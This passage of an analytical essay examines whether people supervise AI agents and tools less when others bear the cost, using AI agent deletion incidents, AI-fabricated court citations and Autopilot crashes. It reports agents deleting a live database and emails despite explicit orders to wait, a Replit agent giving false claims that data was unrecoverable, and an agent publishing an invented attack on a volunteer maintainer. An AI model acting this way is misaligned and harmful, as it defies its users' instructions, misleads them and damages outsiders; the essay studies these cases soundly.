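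To test the hypothesis with data like these, Anthropic would need to know whose property the agent was working on and what it was worth. A freelancer working on a client's shop and a hobbyist working on a personal blog could leave almost identical records, even though the freelancer risks a client's income and the hobbyist risks only a weekend's work. Anthropic would also need to know how often unapproved actions went wrong, because a high rate of automatic approval could otherwise reflect either recklessness or a well-protected user with a reliable agent.

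### Why letting an agent run can be sensible

Automatic approval is not over-delegation when the possible loss is small. The work may be something the user plans to throw away, like a prototype. The agent may be working in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it can't reach anything valuable. Or the user may be able to undo whatever it does.

The checking model can include the last possibility. Suppose that losing a project costs L, restoring it from a backup costs R, and the backup works with probability r. The expected cost of a deletion is then

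r·R + (1 − r)·L.

An owner can be right not to check an agent even when the project is valuable, if the project is backed up. Suppose the project is worth $5,000 and restoring it from a perfect backup takes $50 of the owner's time. As before, checking costs $20 and lowers the chance of a deletion by 4 percentage points. Without the backup, checking saves $200 on average, so the owner should check. With the backup, checking saves $2, so the owner should let the agent run unchecked.

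This conclusion depends heavily on how likely the backup is to work. At 95%, checking saves $11.90 and still isn't worthwhile, but it becomes worthwhile when the probability falls below about 91%. At 80%, it saves $41.60.

People can easily overestimate this probability, because the backup has to survive the same mistake that destroyed the original. A backup that protects well against a broken disk may be useless against an agent with permission to delete both copies. Grigorev, for example, lost his visible backups along with his database. At PocketOS in April 2026, the command that deleted the live database also caused the cloud provider's system to wipe the backups, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

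Reversibility also makes it harder to isolate the effect of who is harmed by an agent's mistakes. People can often restore their own files, but they can't unsend an email or make strangers forget an accusation. A perfectly careful delegator should therefore check an agent more closely when it deals with outsiders than when it edits files with good backups. If a study found that people check equally in both situations, they could be neglecting the outsiders, even though the result would look like evidence against the cost-bearer claim.

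### Two delegators who told the agent to wait

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days "vibe coding" an app with an AI agent from the company Replit. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent wrote the code. On the ninth day he discovered that the agent had deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

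Lemkin had not wanted to give the agent this much freedom. He had declared a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's account, given eleven warnings in capital letters. But the agent still had direct access to the live data. SaaStr had wrongly assumed that the test version of the app used a separate database. It also found that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, so the agent could ignore Lemkin's instructions.

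He had good reason to doubt that the agent would follow them. Tom's Hardware reports that he had already complained of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data". He still seemed positive about Replit at the end of the eighth day, partly because he liked the agent's writing and its response to his ideas. Someone who has watched an agent overwrite code without permission should at least copy the database before continuing, so this looks like over-delegation by someone with his own project at stake. In his defence, he was trying out a new tool, and experiments are useful partly because they show how a tool fails.

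The loss was mostly temporary. The agent told Lemkin that it could not undo the deletion, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described how to restore an app and its database to an earlier state. Lemkin therefore misjudged reversibility in both directions, first taking too little care to protect the database and then believing it was gone when it wasn't. The lost time and worry fell on his company, and the executives and companies listed in the database probably lost little.

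Experience might not have prevented the deletion. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that if he had known how readily AI systems make false statements, "the same things would have happened", except that he would have challenged the claim that the data was gone. Replit announced changes that would do more to prevent a repeat, including automatic separation of test and live databases and a planning-only mode for the agent. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, users can now also restore a live database to an earlier point, with seven days of history on one of the paid plans. This makes it more reasonable to let the agent work unsupervised, at least for mistakes that the user notices within a week.

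The second delegator is Summer Yue, the Meta researcher in Huang's article whose agent kept deleting her email. She works on AI safety as director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs. In early 2026 she was using OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own computer, to sort her email. TechBriefly (2026) reports that it had performed well for weeks on a test inbox with little at stake. She then connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails, and she had to run to her computer because she could not stop it from her phone.

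Yue took more precautions than most people would. She had tested the agent, told it to wait, and removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in its settings, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The article suggests that her main inbox was too large for the agent. When such a system runs out of room for text, it compresses the earlier part of the conversation, which may have removed her instruction to wait.

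If that is what happened, her test was misleading because the small inbox never filled the agent's memory. The test gave her evidence that the agent was reliable, so the warning signs were much weaker than in Lemkin's case. She may still have over-delegated, since an agent that only suggests deletions doesn't need the ability to delete anything. The lost emails were her own, though some people who had written to her may have waited longer for a reply.

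Both cases count against the idea that people are careless because they feel they have little to lose. Lemkin and Yue understood that a deletion would be bad for them, so both told the agent to wait. But these limits were only instructions, which the agent could ignore or lose.

Watching the agent and interrupting it, which Anthropic treats as a sign of good supervision, would not necessarily have helped. Yue was watching and still could not stop the agent in time. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds. The firm had given the agent full access to its live systems instead of confining it to a test environment, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Interruptions are useful when an agent is slowly writing the wrong program, but for a single destructive command the delegator needs either an approval step before it runs or a backup the agent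 can't reach.

We can't estimate from these cases how often people over-delegate when their own work is at stake, because we know of them only through the delegators' own posts. But they show that people can give an agent dangerous permissions even when they have a large personal stake or expert knowledge of AI.

### An agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun harmed someone other than its user. It proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires a human who understands any new code. The agent then researched him and published an angry post. In his first account, copied on Longterm Wiki as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that the post accused him of prejudice, ego and fear of competition, and presented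 invented details as facts.

The agent's owner later came forward anonymously. In messages quoted on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, the owner describes telling the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the owner usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The owner did not read the post about Shambaugh before the agent published it.

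The file that set the agent's personality had contained some warning signs. It told the agent that it was a "scientific programming God" and should not "stand down" if it was right. It is unclear who wrote this, because the agent could edit the file and the owner did not know when some of the lines had appeared. The file also contained a rule against being "an asshole". After the post appeared and the agent reported negative reactions, the owner told it only to "act more professional" and kept it running for six more days. The agent publicly apologized a day after the attack but left the original post online.

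Shambaugh's reputation suffered. In another part of the series, he reports that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent. He then had to deal with a news article about the affair that contained quotations he never wrote. The owner apparently suffered no consequence beyond the trouble of shutting the agent down. Since nobody could trace the agent to a person, a lawsuit would have had no obvious defendant.

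The owner ran the agent in a sandbox with its own accounts so that it could not leak the owner's personal data. Like the seat belt in Peltzman's argument, this reduced the owner's potential loss but did nothing for the strangers the agent dealt with, whose only protection was a line in a settings file.

Of the incidents here, this one best fits the cost-bearer claim, because the two precautions being compared involve the same person and the same system. But it is only one case, based on an anonymous account that nobody has verified. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted by itself, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. If either of the last two is right, the post was deliberate harassment and unrelated to poor checking.

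The owner may also have failed to foresee the danger to others, rather than being indifferent to it. Leaking private data is a familiar risk, whereas Shambaugh believed that his was the first case of its kind. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes a similar agent that has since caused trouble for volunteers there, writing several blog posts complaining about the editors who had banned it. Someone who sets up an agent like this today has less excuse for not foreseeing the problem.

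The two precautions also took different amounts of effort. A sandbox takes some work to set up, but then protects the owner's data with little further work. Protecting other people would have meant reading every post before it appeared, and the owner had set up the blog partly to avoid getting messages from the agent. An owner who cared equally about everyone might still have chosen the sandbox first. Effort doesn't explain as well why the owner left the agent running for six days after the attack. By then the owner knew that the agent had hurt someone, and switching it off would have taken almost no work.

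## Court filings by lawyers and by people representing themselves

The evidence from MJ Rathbun's owner is one person's unverified account. By contrast, more than a thousand documented court filings cite legal cases that an AI system made up. Some came from lawyers and others from people representing themselves. A lawyer who files invented cases may lose a client's lawsuit, whereas a self-represented litigant may lose their own. If bearing the loss makes people much more careful, self-represented litigants should check an AI's citations more thoroughly than lawyers do.

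### How an invented case reaches a court

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, usually by name, volume and page. A language model can write a correctly formatted citation that leads to no case, or to the wrong one. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The volume and page are real, but the case printed there is Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.

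Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. The early GPT-3.5 models invented or mismatched about 25% of them, a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o 1.23%, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, 6.57%. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.1, so the current rate may differ. At 6.57%, a brief with 20 citations would have a 74% chance of containing at least one bad citation if the errors were independent. They probably cluster in certain briefs, which would lower that chance.

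Models also cite real cases for things those cases don't say. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this by asking models which of several legal rulings a court was citing a case for. In 1,670 of the questions, Demir replaced the right answer with "none of these". Six ordinary language models still picked a wrong ruling between 38% and 86% of the time. People who ask a chatbot for a case to support a point may therefore get one even when no case supports it.

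If the filer doesn't look up the citation, somebody else has to. The opposing lawyer searches for the case, fails to find it and tells the court. A clerk or judge repeats the search, and the judge may then order the filer to explain and may hold a hearing. The opposing party pays for its lawyer's time, the public pays for the court's time, and people with other cases wait longer. If the filer is a lawyer, the client may also lose, as in Flycatcher.

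Invented citations sometimes do damage beyond the case in which they are filed. In Mata v. Avianca, the first well-known case of this kind, the judge attached one of the invented decisions to his 2023 order as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal databases, then added the full text of the fake decision, with links to the other fake cases it cited. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that they removed it within days.

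Neither lawyers nor people representing themselves bear the whole loss. People representing themselves bear the damage to their own case, but not the burden on the opponent and the court. Lawyers pass more of the loss on to others, but they can be fined, publicly embarrassed or have their licence suspended.

A lawyer may have more to lose in total. Suppose a self-represented litigant has a 5% chance of winning $20,000. Their case is worth $1,000 on average, so an invented citation could cost them roughly that much, apart from any fine. A lawyer who files the same citation for a client could lose months of income. Because the self-represented litigant bears a larger share of a smaller loss, the comparison tests the cost-bearer claim less directly than it seems to. The felt-stakes claim depends on how the litigant sees the stakes, and someone who is sure of winning will feel that the full $20,000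 is at stake.

### What the database counts

Most figures about invented citations come from a public database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher. He includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He excludes cases where the invented content itself was only alleged, and he does not try to track all fake citations or all use of AI in court. The database also omits invented cases that nobody notices and those that a judge notices but doesn't mention.

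On 12 October 2026, the database listed 2,184 cases worldwide, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that analysed the entries. Demir, writing the same month, gives a total of 2,203 cases, including 1,264 from 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

Vaquill counted 885 US cases involving self-represented litigants and 587 involving lawyers. Two earlier counts, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) and eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad as You Think*, showed almost the same split.

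| Date of the count | Self-represented | Lawyers | Self-represented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (Pfefferkorn) | 160 | 114 | 58% |
| March 2026 (eDiscovery Today) | 412 | 257 | 62% |
| October 2026 (Vaquill) | 885 | 587 | 60% |

Both groups' cases grew more than fivefold in a year, so whatever is driving the growth seems to affect lawyers and laypeople about equally.

### Which lawyers appear in it

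Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, read the court orders in the 114 lawyer cases and looked up the firms involved. Of 129 firms and government offices, 50% were solo practices and 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's lawyer was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%, and the rest were in areas such as bankruptcy and family law. The AI tool was named in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved some version of ChatGPT.

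Lawyers who practise alone arguably bear more of the cost of their mistakes than lawyers at large firms, because they have nobody to share a fine or a damaged reputation with. If bearing the cost were the main influence on checking, we might expect them to appear less often in these cases. But they also have less help, while large firms can afford staff to check citations. Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time for not checking.

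Pfefferkorn's figures don't show that small firms are more careless, because she didn't know how many AI-assisted briefs each kind of firm files. The comparison between lawyers and self-represented litigants has the same problem.

### Why 60% of the cases is not an error rate

If self-represented litigants account for 60% of the filings in the database, they could be more careful than lawyers or much less careful, depending on how many AI-assisted documents each group files. Suppose the two groups file 100,000 such documents and 1,000 end up in the database, 600 of them from self-represented litigants. If self-represented litigants filed 70,000 of the documents, 0.86% of theirs would be in the database, about two thirds of the lawyers' rate of 1.33%. If they filed only 30,000, their rate would be 2%, 3.5 times the lawyers' 0.57%. The two rates are equal only if self-represented litigants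 file 60% of the AI-assisted documents.

The best evidence on how many filings people representing themselves write comes from *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), which analyses records of more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. Cases with a self-represented party made up about 11% of the total for nearly two decades, then 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Their number rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

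Shah and Levy used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, to check a random sample of 200 complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit) from each year between 2019 and 2026. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The share it flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026.

The sample mixes complaints by lawyers with complaints by self-represented litigants, so it doesn't show how often each group uses AI. Complaints by self-represented litigants are underrepresented because the archive that supplied the documents depends on uploads from users who are mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* wrongly describes all 1,600 complaints as self-represented filings.

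The Georgetown response also argues that economic hardship could explain the rise in self-represented cases, and that AI detectors are unreliable on text unlike what their makers tested them on. The first objection matters little here, because we need to know who uses AI, not whether AI caused the lawsuits. The second is more relevant, but the detector flagged one complaint in 800 from before ChatGPT, so it doesn't seem prone to false alarms on legal text. It could still miss AI text that someone had edited.

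In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs for signs of AI writing, such as unusually even sentence lengths, and compared those from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share with strong signs of AI rose by 9.8 percentage points across all complaints, and by 13.9 points among those not written on a standard court form. The study has no matching figure for lawyers.

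These studies still allow a rough estimate. If self-represented litigants write 16.8% of all court documents, the same as their share of cases, they would have to use AI about seven times as often as lawyers to write 60% of the AI-assisted documents. Cohen-Sasson found that self-represented plaintiffs brought 22.3% of cases in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. At that share, they would have to use AI about five times as often.

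A sevenfold difference would be surprising. If Shah and Levy's 2025 sample had the same mix of filers as the courts, a difference that large would imply that about 5% of lawyers' complaints and well over a third of self-represented litigants' complaints contained AI text. Those rates are far above Cohen-Sasson's, but his are averages that include 2023, when few people used AI this way, and his method catches only the more obvious cases. The required difference is probably even larger, because the other side in a self-represented case usually has a lawyer, so lawyers write many of the documents in those cases too.

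So my best guess is that an AI-assisted document is more likely to end up in the database if a self-represented litigant filed it than if a lawyer did. If bearing the cost oneself strongly reduced over-delegation, we would expect the opposite. But about a third of the US cases in the database come from state courts, where more people represent themselves, and the two studies leave out prisoners, many of whom also have no lawyer. Both facts would narrow the gap.

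Differences in detection could further narrow the gap between self-represented litigants and lawyers. A self-represented litigant usually faces a lawyer who has Westlaw and strong reason to check citations, while a lawyer suing an unrepresented person may face no such scrutiny. If courts and opponents are twice as likely to notice an invented citation when it comes from a self-represented litigant, the ratio of self-represented litigants' actual errors to lawyers' is half the ratio in recorded cases. On the other hand, a judge can dismiss a self-represented litigant's weak complaint without discussing its citations, which would leave any invented ones unrecorded.

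### What self-represented litigants stand to lose

Shah and Levy also examined how self-represented cases resolved within 180 days ended. Judges dismissed about 60% of them before AI chatbots arrived and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and wins stayed below 1%. Cases took about as long as before, but by mid-2025 the total number of entries from self-represented cases in each court's records had risen by 158%. The additional entries create work for judges, clerks and opponents, even when every citation is real.

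Complaints with signs of AI writing did somewhat worse in Cohen-Sasson's data. Among completed cases that did not use a standard form, judges dismissed 61.1% of those with AI signs and 53.6% of the others. The AI group also had a lower win rate, 6.4% compared with 8.4%, but this difference could easily be chance because the group had only 47 judgments.

These figures don't show that AI harmed anyone's case. Interviewed for Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Cohen-Sasson suggests that the effort of writing a complaint used to deter people with weak claims, and that a lawyer might have warned them, whereas AI tends to agree with them. If so, the extra dismissals come from weak cases that people would not have filed before.

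The low success rates suggest that many self-represented litigants have little to lose by citing carelessly, because an invented case takes no value from a claim that a judge will dismiss anyway. Few of these litigants are likely to see their claims that way, however, since people rarely start a lawsuit they expect to lose. A litigant who trusts a chatbot's encouragement may feel that the stakes are high and still see no reason to check its output.

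### Other reasons not to check

Self-represented litigants might check less than lawyers even if they cared more about the result, partly because they rarely have access to Westlaw or Lexis. One litigant in New York gave lack of access as his excuse, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026).

People representing themselves have a better excuse for missing some errors than others. Anyone can search CourtListener, a free archive of US court opinions, and a case that doesn't appear there or anywhere else online should at least arouse suspicion. A layperson will find it much harder to see that a real case doesn't support the argument, because that takes legal training as well as access. In the checking model, this means that checking takes a layperson more effort and catches fewer errors.

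AI tools can only partly replace human checking. Liu and colleagues built a checker using GPT-5 with access to legal databases and tested it on 1,300 excerpts, most of them from real briefs with deliberately inserted errors. It found 84.4% of the errors, but judging from the reported scores, around six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. A lawyer can rule out a false alarm in minutes, but someone without a database may be unable to tell whether a warning is correct.

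Self-represented litigants may also start with worse drafts. Some lawyers use research tools that retrieve real cases before answering. In a study that Demir cites, these tools gave false answers to 17% to 33% of queries. The rate for general-purpose models was at least 58% in another study, though both studies predate current models. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that laypeople's vague or mistaken questions may lead to more invented law, because a model may answer as if a false premise were true. When a draft contains more errors, the same amount of checking misses more of them.

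A person who can't afford a lawyer also gains more from delegating. Their alternative to an AI-written brief may be no brief, so accepting some risk of error can be sensible for them, even if it is costly for the opponent. Nan Zhong, a Google engineering manager, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before using AI to sue four universities that had rejected his son, Law360 Pulse reports. He has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. His case also shows that people without a lawyer are not always poor. In Cohen-Sasson's data, 27.3% of plaintiffs whose complaints showed signs of AI had a fee waiver for low income, compared with 24.4% of the others, but the difference is not significant.

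Some people don't know that a fluent and detailed citation can be false. Liu and colleagues cite courts that have observed this among self-represented litigants, and Pfefferkorn found that many of the lawyers in her sample hadn't understood it either. The AI-flagged complaints that Cohen-Sasson studied contained about 37% more legal citations per thousand words than the others, so the person filing them has more to check and may also find them more convincing.

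Comparing lawyers who act for clients with lawyers who act for themselves would be more informative, since both have legal training and usually have access to legal databases. Pfefferkorn's sample includes one lawyer of the second kind, who allegedly filed AI-invented material in their own disciplinary proceeding. One case can't show how common this is, but it can't be explained by ignorance of legal research or by the loss falling on a client.

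### Sanctions that return the cost to the filer

Judges can make filers pay for the trouble they cause, which economic models of liability predict will lead to more checking. A federal judge in California ordered a man to pay more than $66,000 of his opponents' legal fees, the largest award against a self-represented litigant that the database had recorded by March 2026. He was suing ICANN and Verisign, which manage internet addresses, over the rights to names such as "a.com". *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that the other side had asked for more than $210,000 for looking up fake citations and answering what the judge called "bad faith" litigation. If he pays in full, he will cover about 31% of what they claimed.

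The award did not make him noticeably more careful. Before it, he had apologised for invented citations and then filed more. After it, he appealed with a 456-page brief. Most of the brief consisted of motions he had already filed, including at least two that the judge had criticised for invented citations. He is hardly typical, because he has pursued the same grievance since at least 2008. Charlotin told Strom that many of the self-represented litigants who are fined are "vexatious litigants", people who repeatedly bring groundless cases.

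Most self-represented litigants pay nothing. Strom counted at least 24 who had received monetary sanctions by March 2026, about 6% of the 412 cases that eDiscovery Today counted that month. Among 587 cases involving lawyers, Vaquill found a payment of more than $1 in 158 (27%) and a professional sanction in 116 (20%).

Individual entries in the database show the same leniency. I tallied 46 US entries dated from 31 March to 8 April 2026. Of the 32 self-represented litigants, 24 received a warning, an admonishment or no recorded penalty. Four had a case or claim dismissed, at least two of them because they had used AI. Of the 14 lawyers, four received only a warning or admonishment. Five had to explain themselves, which could lead to a penalty later, and five received sanctions, including payments of $35,603 and $55,597.

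Milder treatment of people without legal training may be fair, but it confounds the comparison. If self-represented litigants do check less, one reason may be that they expect a warning while lawyers expect a fine. In that case, the court data would be compatible with the felt-stakes claim, because lawyers would have more to lose personally.

Even lawyers typically pay little. The median payment in Vaquill's count is $3,000, and the largest is $110,204.38. If checking a brief takes two hours of a lawyer's time, worth $600, the risk of a $3,000 payment would justify the check only if skipping it raised the chance of having to pay by more than 20 percentage points. The threat to a lawyer's reputation and licence is probably a stronger reason to check.

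The penalty also depends partly on what the lawyer does after someone finds the error. In Fletcher v. Experian, a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. This encourages honesty, which saves the court time, but it also lets a lawyer who skips the check reduce the penalty by apologising quickly.

### Do sanctions deter?

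Judges increasingly argue that light sanctions have not worked. Liu and colleagues point out that invented citations have kept increasing despite well-publicised penalties. US cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The number of lawyer cases could rise even if sanctions deter some lawyers, because lawyers are using AI more. Between 2024 and 2025, lawyer cases rose about fifteenfold, while the share of complaints with AI text in Shah and Levy's sample only tripled. Judges and opponents probably also became much better at noticing invented citations. The two growth rates have since become more similar. At the 2026 pace, lawyer cases would reach about 466 by the end of the year, 2.2 times the 2025 figure, while the share of complaints with AI text rose 1.7 times between 2025 and early 2026. Sanctions may have started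 to work, or detection may have stopped improving so quickly, but these figures don't show which.

Repeat offenders are a little more informative. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who appeared in more than one case, including one whom courts called out four times in 30 days. But some of them may have filed their later documents before anyone objected to the earlier ones, and she did not study how many lawyers stopped after a first sanction.

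None of this research measures whether sanctions make people check more, but new court rules may provide an opportunity to find out. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that their citations are accurate, while the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi had considered and rejected a certification rule for AI. Researchers could randomly sample briefs from courts with and without such rules, before and after the change, and look up every citation, including those that nobody had challenged. The sample would need some briefs from before 2022, because Liu and colleagues' checker also found citation errors in briefs that lawyers had written before ChatGPT existed.

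## Driver assistance, where drivers and pedestrians share the danger

Drivers who stop watching the road in a car that steers itself risk death, not just the fine that lawyers risk when they don't check an AI's citations. With partial driving automation, the car stays in its lane, holds a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example. The driver must still always watch the road, know what the system can't handle and be ready to take over at any moment. The same person therefore delegates the steering and checks it. If people are careful when their own mistakes would hurt them, we would expect them to be very careful in these cars.

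### Crashes that killed the driver

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has examined several fatal crashes in which Autopilot was on. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S. The car went under the trailer at 74 mph, killing the man driving it. The truck driver was unhurt. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reports that Autopilot was active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and that the car detected its driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. It warned him seven times to hold the wheel. He last touched the controls almost two minutes before the crash, to raise his speed.

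The NTSB blamed the crash on the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It also concluded that the car driver did not understand the system's limits. Autopilot could not recognise a truck crossing its path, and the owner's manual said to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads. But investigators could not find out why he wasn't watching. He had also received eight speeding tickets in about five years, so, with or without Autopilot, he may have taken more risks than most drivers.

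The next death is hard to explain by ignorance of the system's limits. In March 2018 a 38-year-old Apple engineer was commuting through Mountain View, California, in a Tesla Model X. Autopilot steered the car into the paved wedge between the motorway and a left exit and accelerated, and the car hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), a strategy game was open on his phone, and the phone was using about as much data as online play requires. He did not brake or steer. He died, and a driver in another car had minor injuries.

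He knew about this fault. Four days earlier he had texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning" at the same interchange. The car's records show that Autopilot had twice steered left in what appeared to be the same area, once on the morning of the text, and that he pulled the car back within two seconds each time. His phone's logs show that the game was active during his commute every day that week, including the day of the text.

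This case is the hardest so far to reconcile with the willingness brake. The driver's own life was at stake, he knew where the system failed, and he could have prevented the crash by putting down his phone for the few seconds it took to pass the exit. Perhaps his earlier corrections convinced him that he would always react in time.

The third driver, a 50-year-old man in Delray Beach, Florida, died on his daily commute in March 2019 when his Tesla struck a truck crossing the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that he had switched on Autopilot 9.9 seconds before the crash and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. He was travelling at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone. The truck driver, who had failed to give way, was unhurt.

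The NTSB again attributed the car driver's inattention to overreliance, but the evidence is weaker than in the other two cases. People look away for several seconds even in ordinary cars, and phone records show that he wasn't calling or texting. His wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot with her in the car, though he may have been more careful then, either for her safety or because she could see what he was doing.

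### Crashes that killed someone else

Five days before the Mountain View crash, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. Unlike the Teslas, the car was experimental and was supposed to drive itself while an employee supervised. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the operator was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact. The NTSB's Mountain View report adds that she had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator was unhurt, but she later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

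Uber, not the operator, had chosen to delegate the driving, although this looks like someone being careless with a stranger's life. The company employed her to do the checking. It had also turned off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking. Uber's own system did not brake in an emergency to soften a crash, and the company relied on the operator to step in. The NTSB criticised Uber for doing too little about "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works.

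The cost-bearer claim therefore fits Uber better than it fits the operator. The managers who made these decisions were not in the car, so a crash could not kill them. But the company had plenty to lose. FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash* reports that it settled with Herzberg's family soon afterwards, and a death was also an obvious threat to its testing programme.

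In *Death By Uber 4*, Green criticises the NTSB for naming the operator as the main cause of the crash. She had completed the test route 72 times, and he argues that anyone would have lost vigilance. That explains well why her mind might wander, but less convincingly why she watched television, which was a choice even if boredom encouraged it.

In the other case, George McGee was driving his Model S, which had Autopilot, through Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. His car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. McGee survived, but the crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

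The cost-bearer claim depends on the share of the loss that a driver can expect before a crash, so the five crashes shouldn't be sorted by victim, with the first three counted against the claim and the other two in its favour. Drivers who look away don't know what they will hit. McGee took much the same gamble as the engineer in Mountain View, and at 62 mph he faced a substantial risk himself. If he had hit a truck or a concrete barrier, he might have been the one who died.

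In slow city driving, by contrast, a belted driver who hits a pedestrian will probably be unhurt. Comparing how closely the same drivers watch the road in cities and on motorways would be a somewhat better test, though city driving also demands more attention and there is more to look at.

### The Benavides verdict

In August 2025 a Miami jury decided the lawsuit that Benavides Leon's family and Angulo had brought against Tesla, putting about two thirds of the fault on McGee and one third on Tesla. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, describes the verdict as the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

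Tesla's share was about $243 million, which Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case* breaks down into $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The article also reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement. If $42.6 million is a third of the compensation, the jury valued the victims' losses at roughly $129 million and McGee's share at about $86 million.

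Hardly any private driver could pay $86 million. Once an award to the victims exceeds a driver's savings and insurance, increasing it doesn't increase what the driver can lose, which is the limit of liability that Shavell described. Drivers still fear injury and prison, and those fears probably matter more to most people than the fear of a lawsuit.

The verdict gives manufacturers a stronger reason to build cars that detect when the driver isn't watching. In theory, it could also make drivers less careful, as De Chiara and colleagues' model predicts when the developer pays for the harm. I doubt this effect is large in cars, since a driver can't shift the risk of dying to Tesla.

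Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in a decision made public in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal was still pending in August. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups want the appeals court to throw out the whole award, and object to what they see as a new duty to install features that aren't standard in the industry. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems died in committee in March.

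### Why counting the dead doesn't reveal motive

Five crashes are too few to show whether inattentive drivers more often kill themselves or other people, and federal data don't yet settle the question either. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has two large investigations into Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that still requires constant supervision.

NHTSA opened the first investigation in October 2025, covering 2.88 million Teslas. It was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, such as driving through red lights, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). The second investigation concerns whether the system notices when glare or dust is blocking its cameras' view. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that NHTSA escalated it in March 2026 to cover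 about 3.2 million cars, after nine crashes, one of them fatal. Neither set of totals separates people inside the Tesla from people outside it. The crash reports that manufacturers must send to NHTSA record what the car hit and how serious the worst injury was, but not who suffered it.

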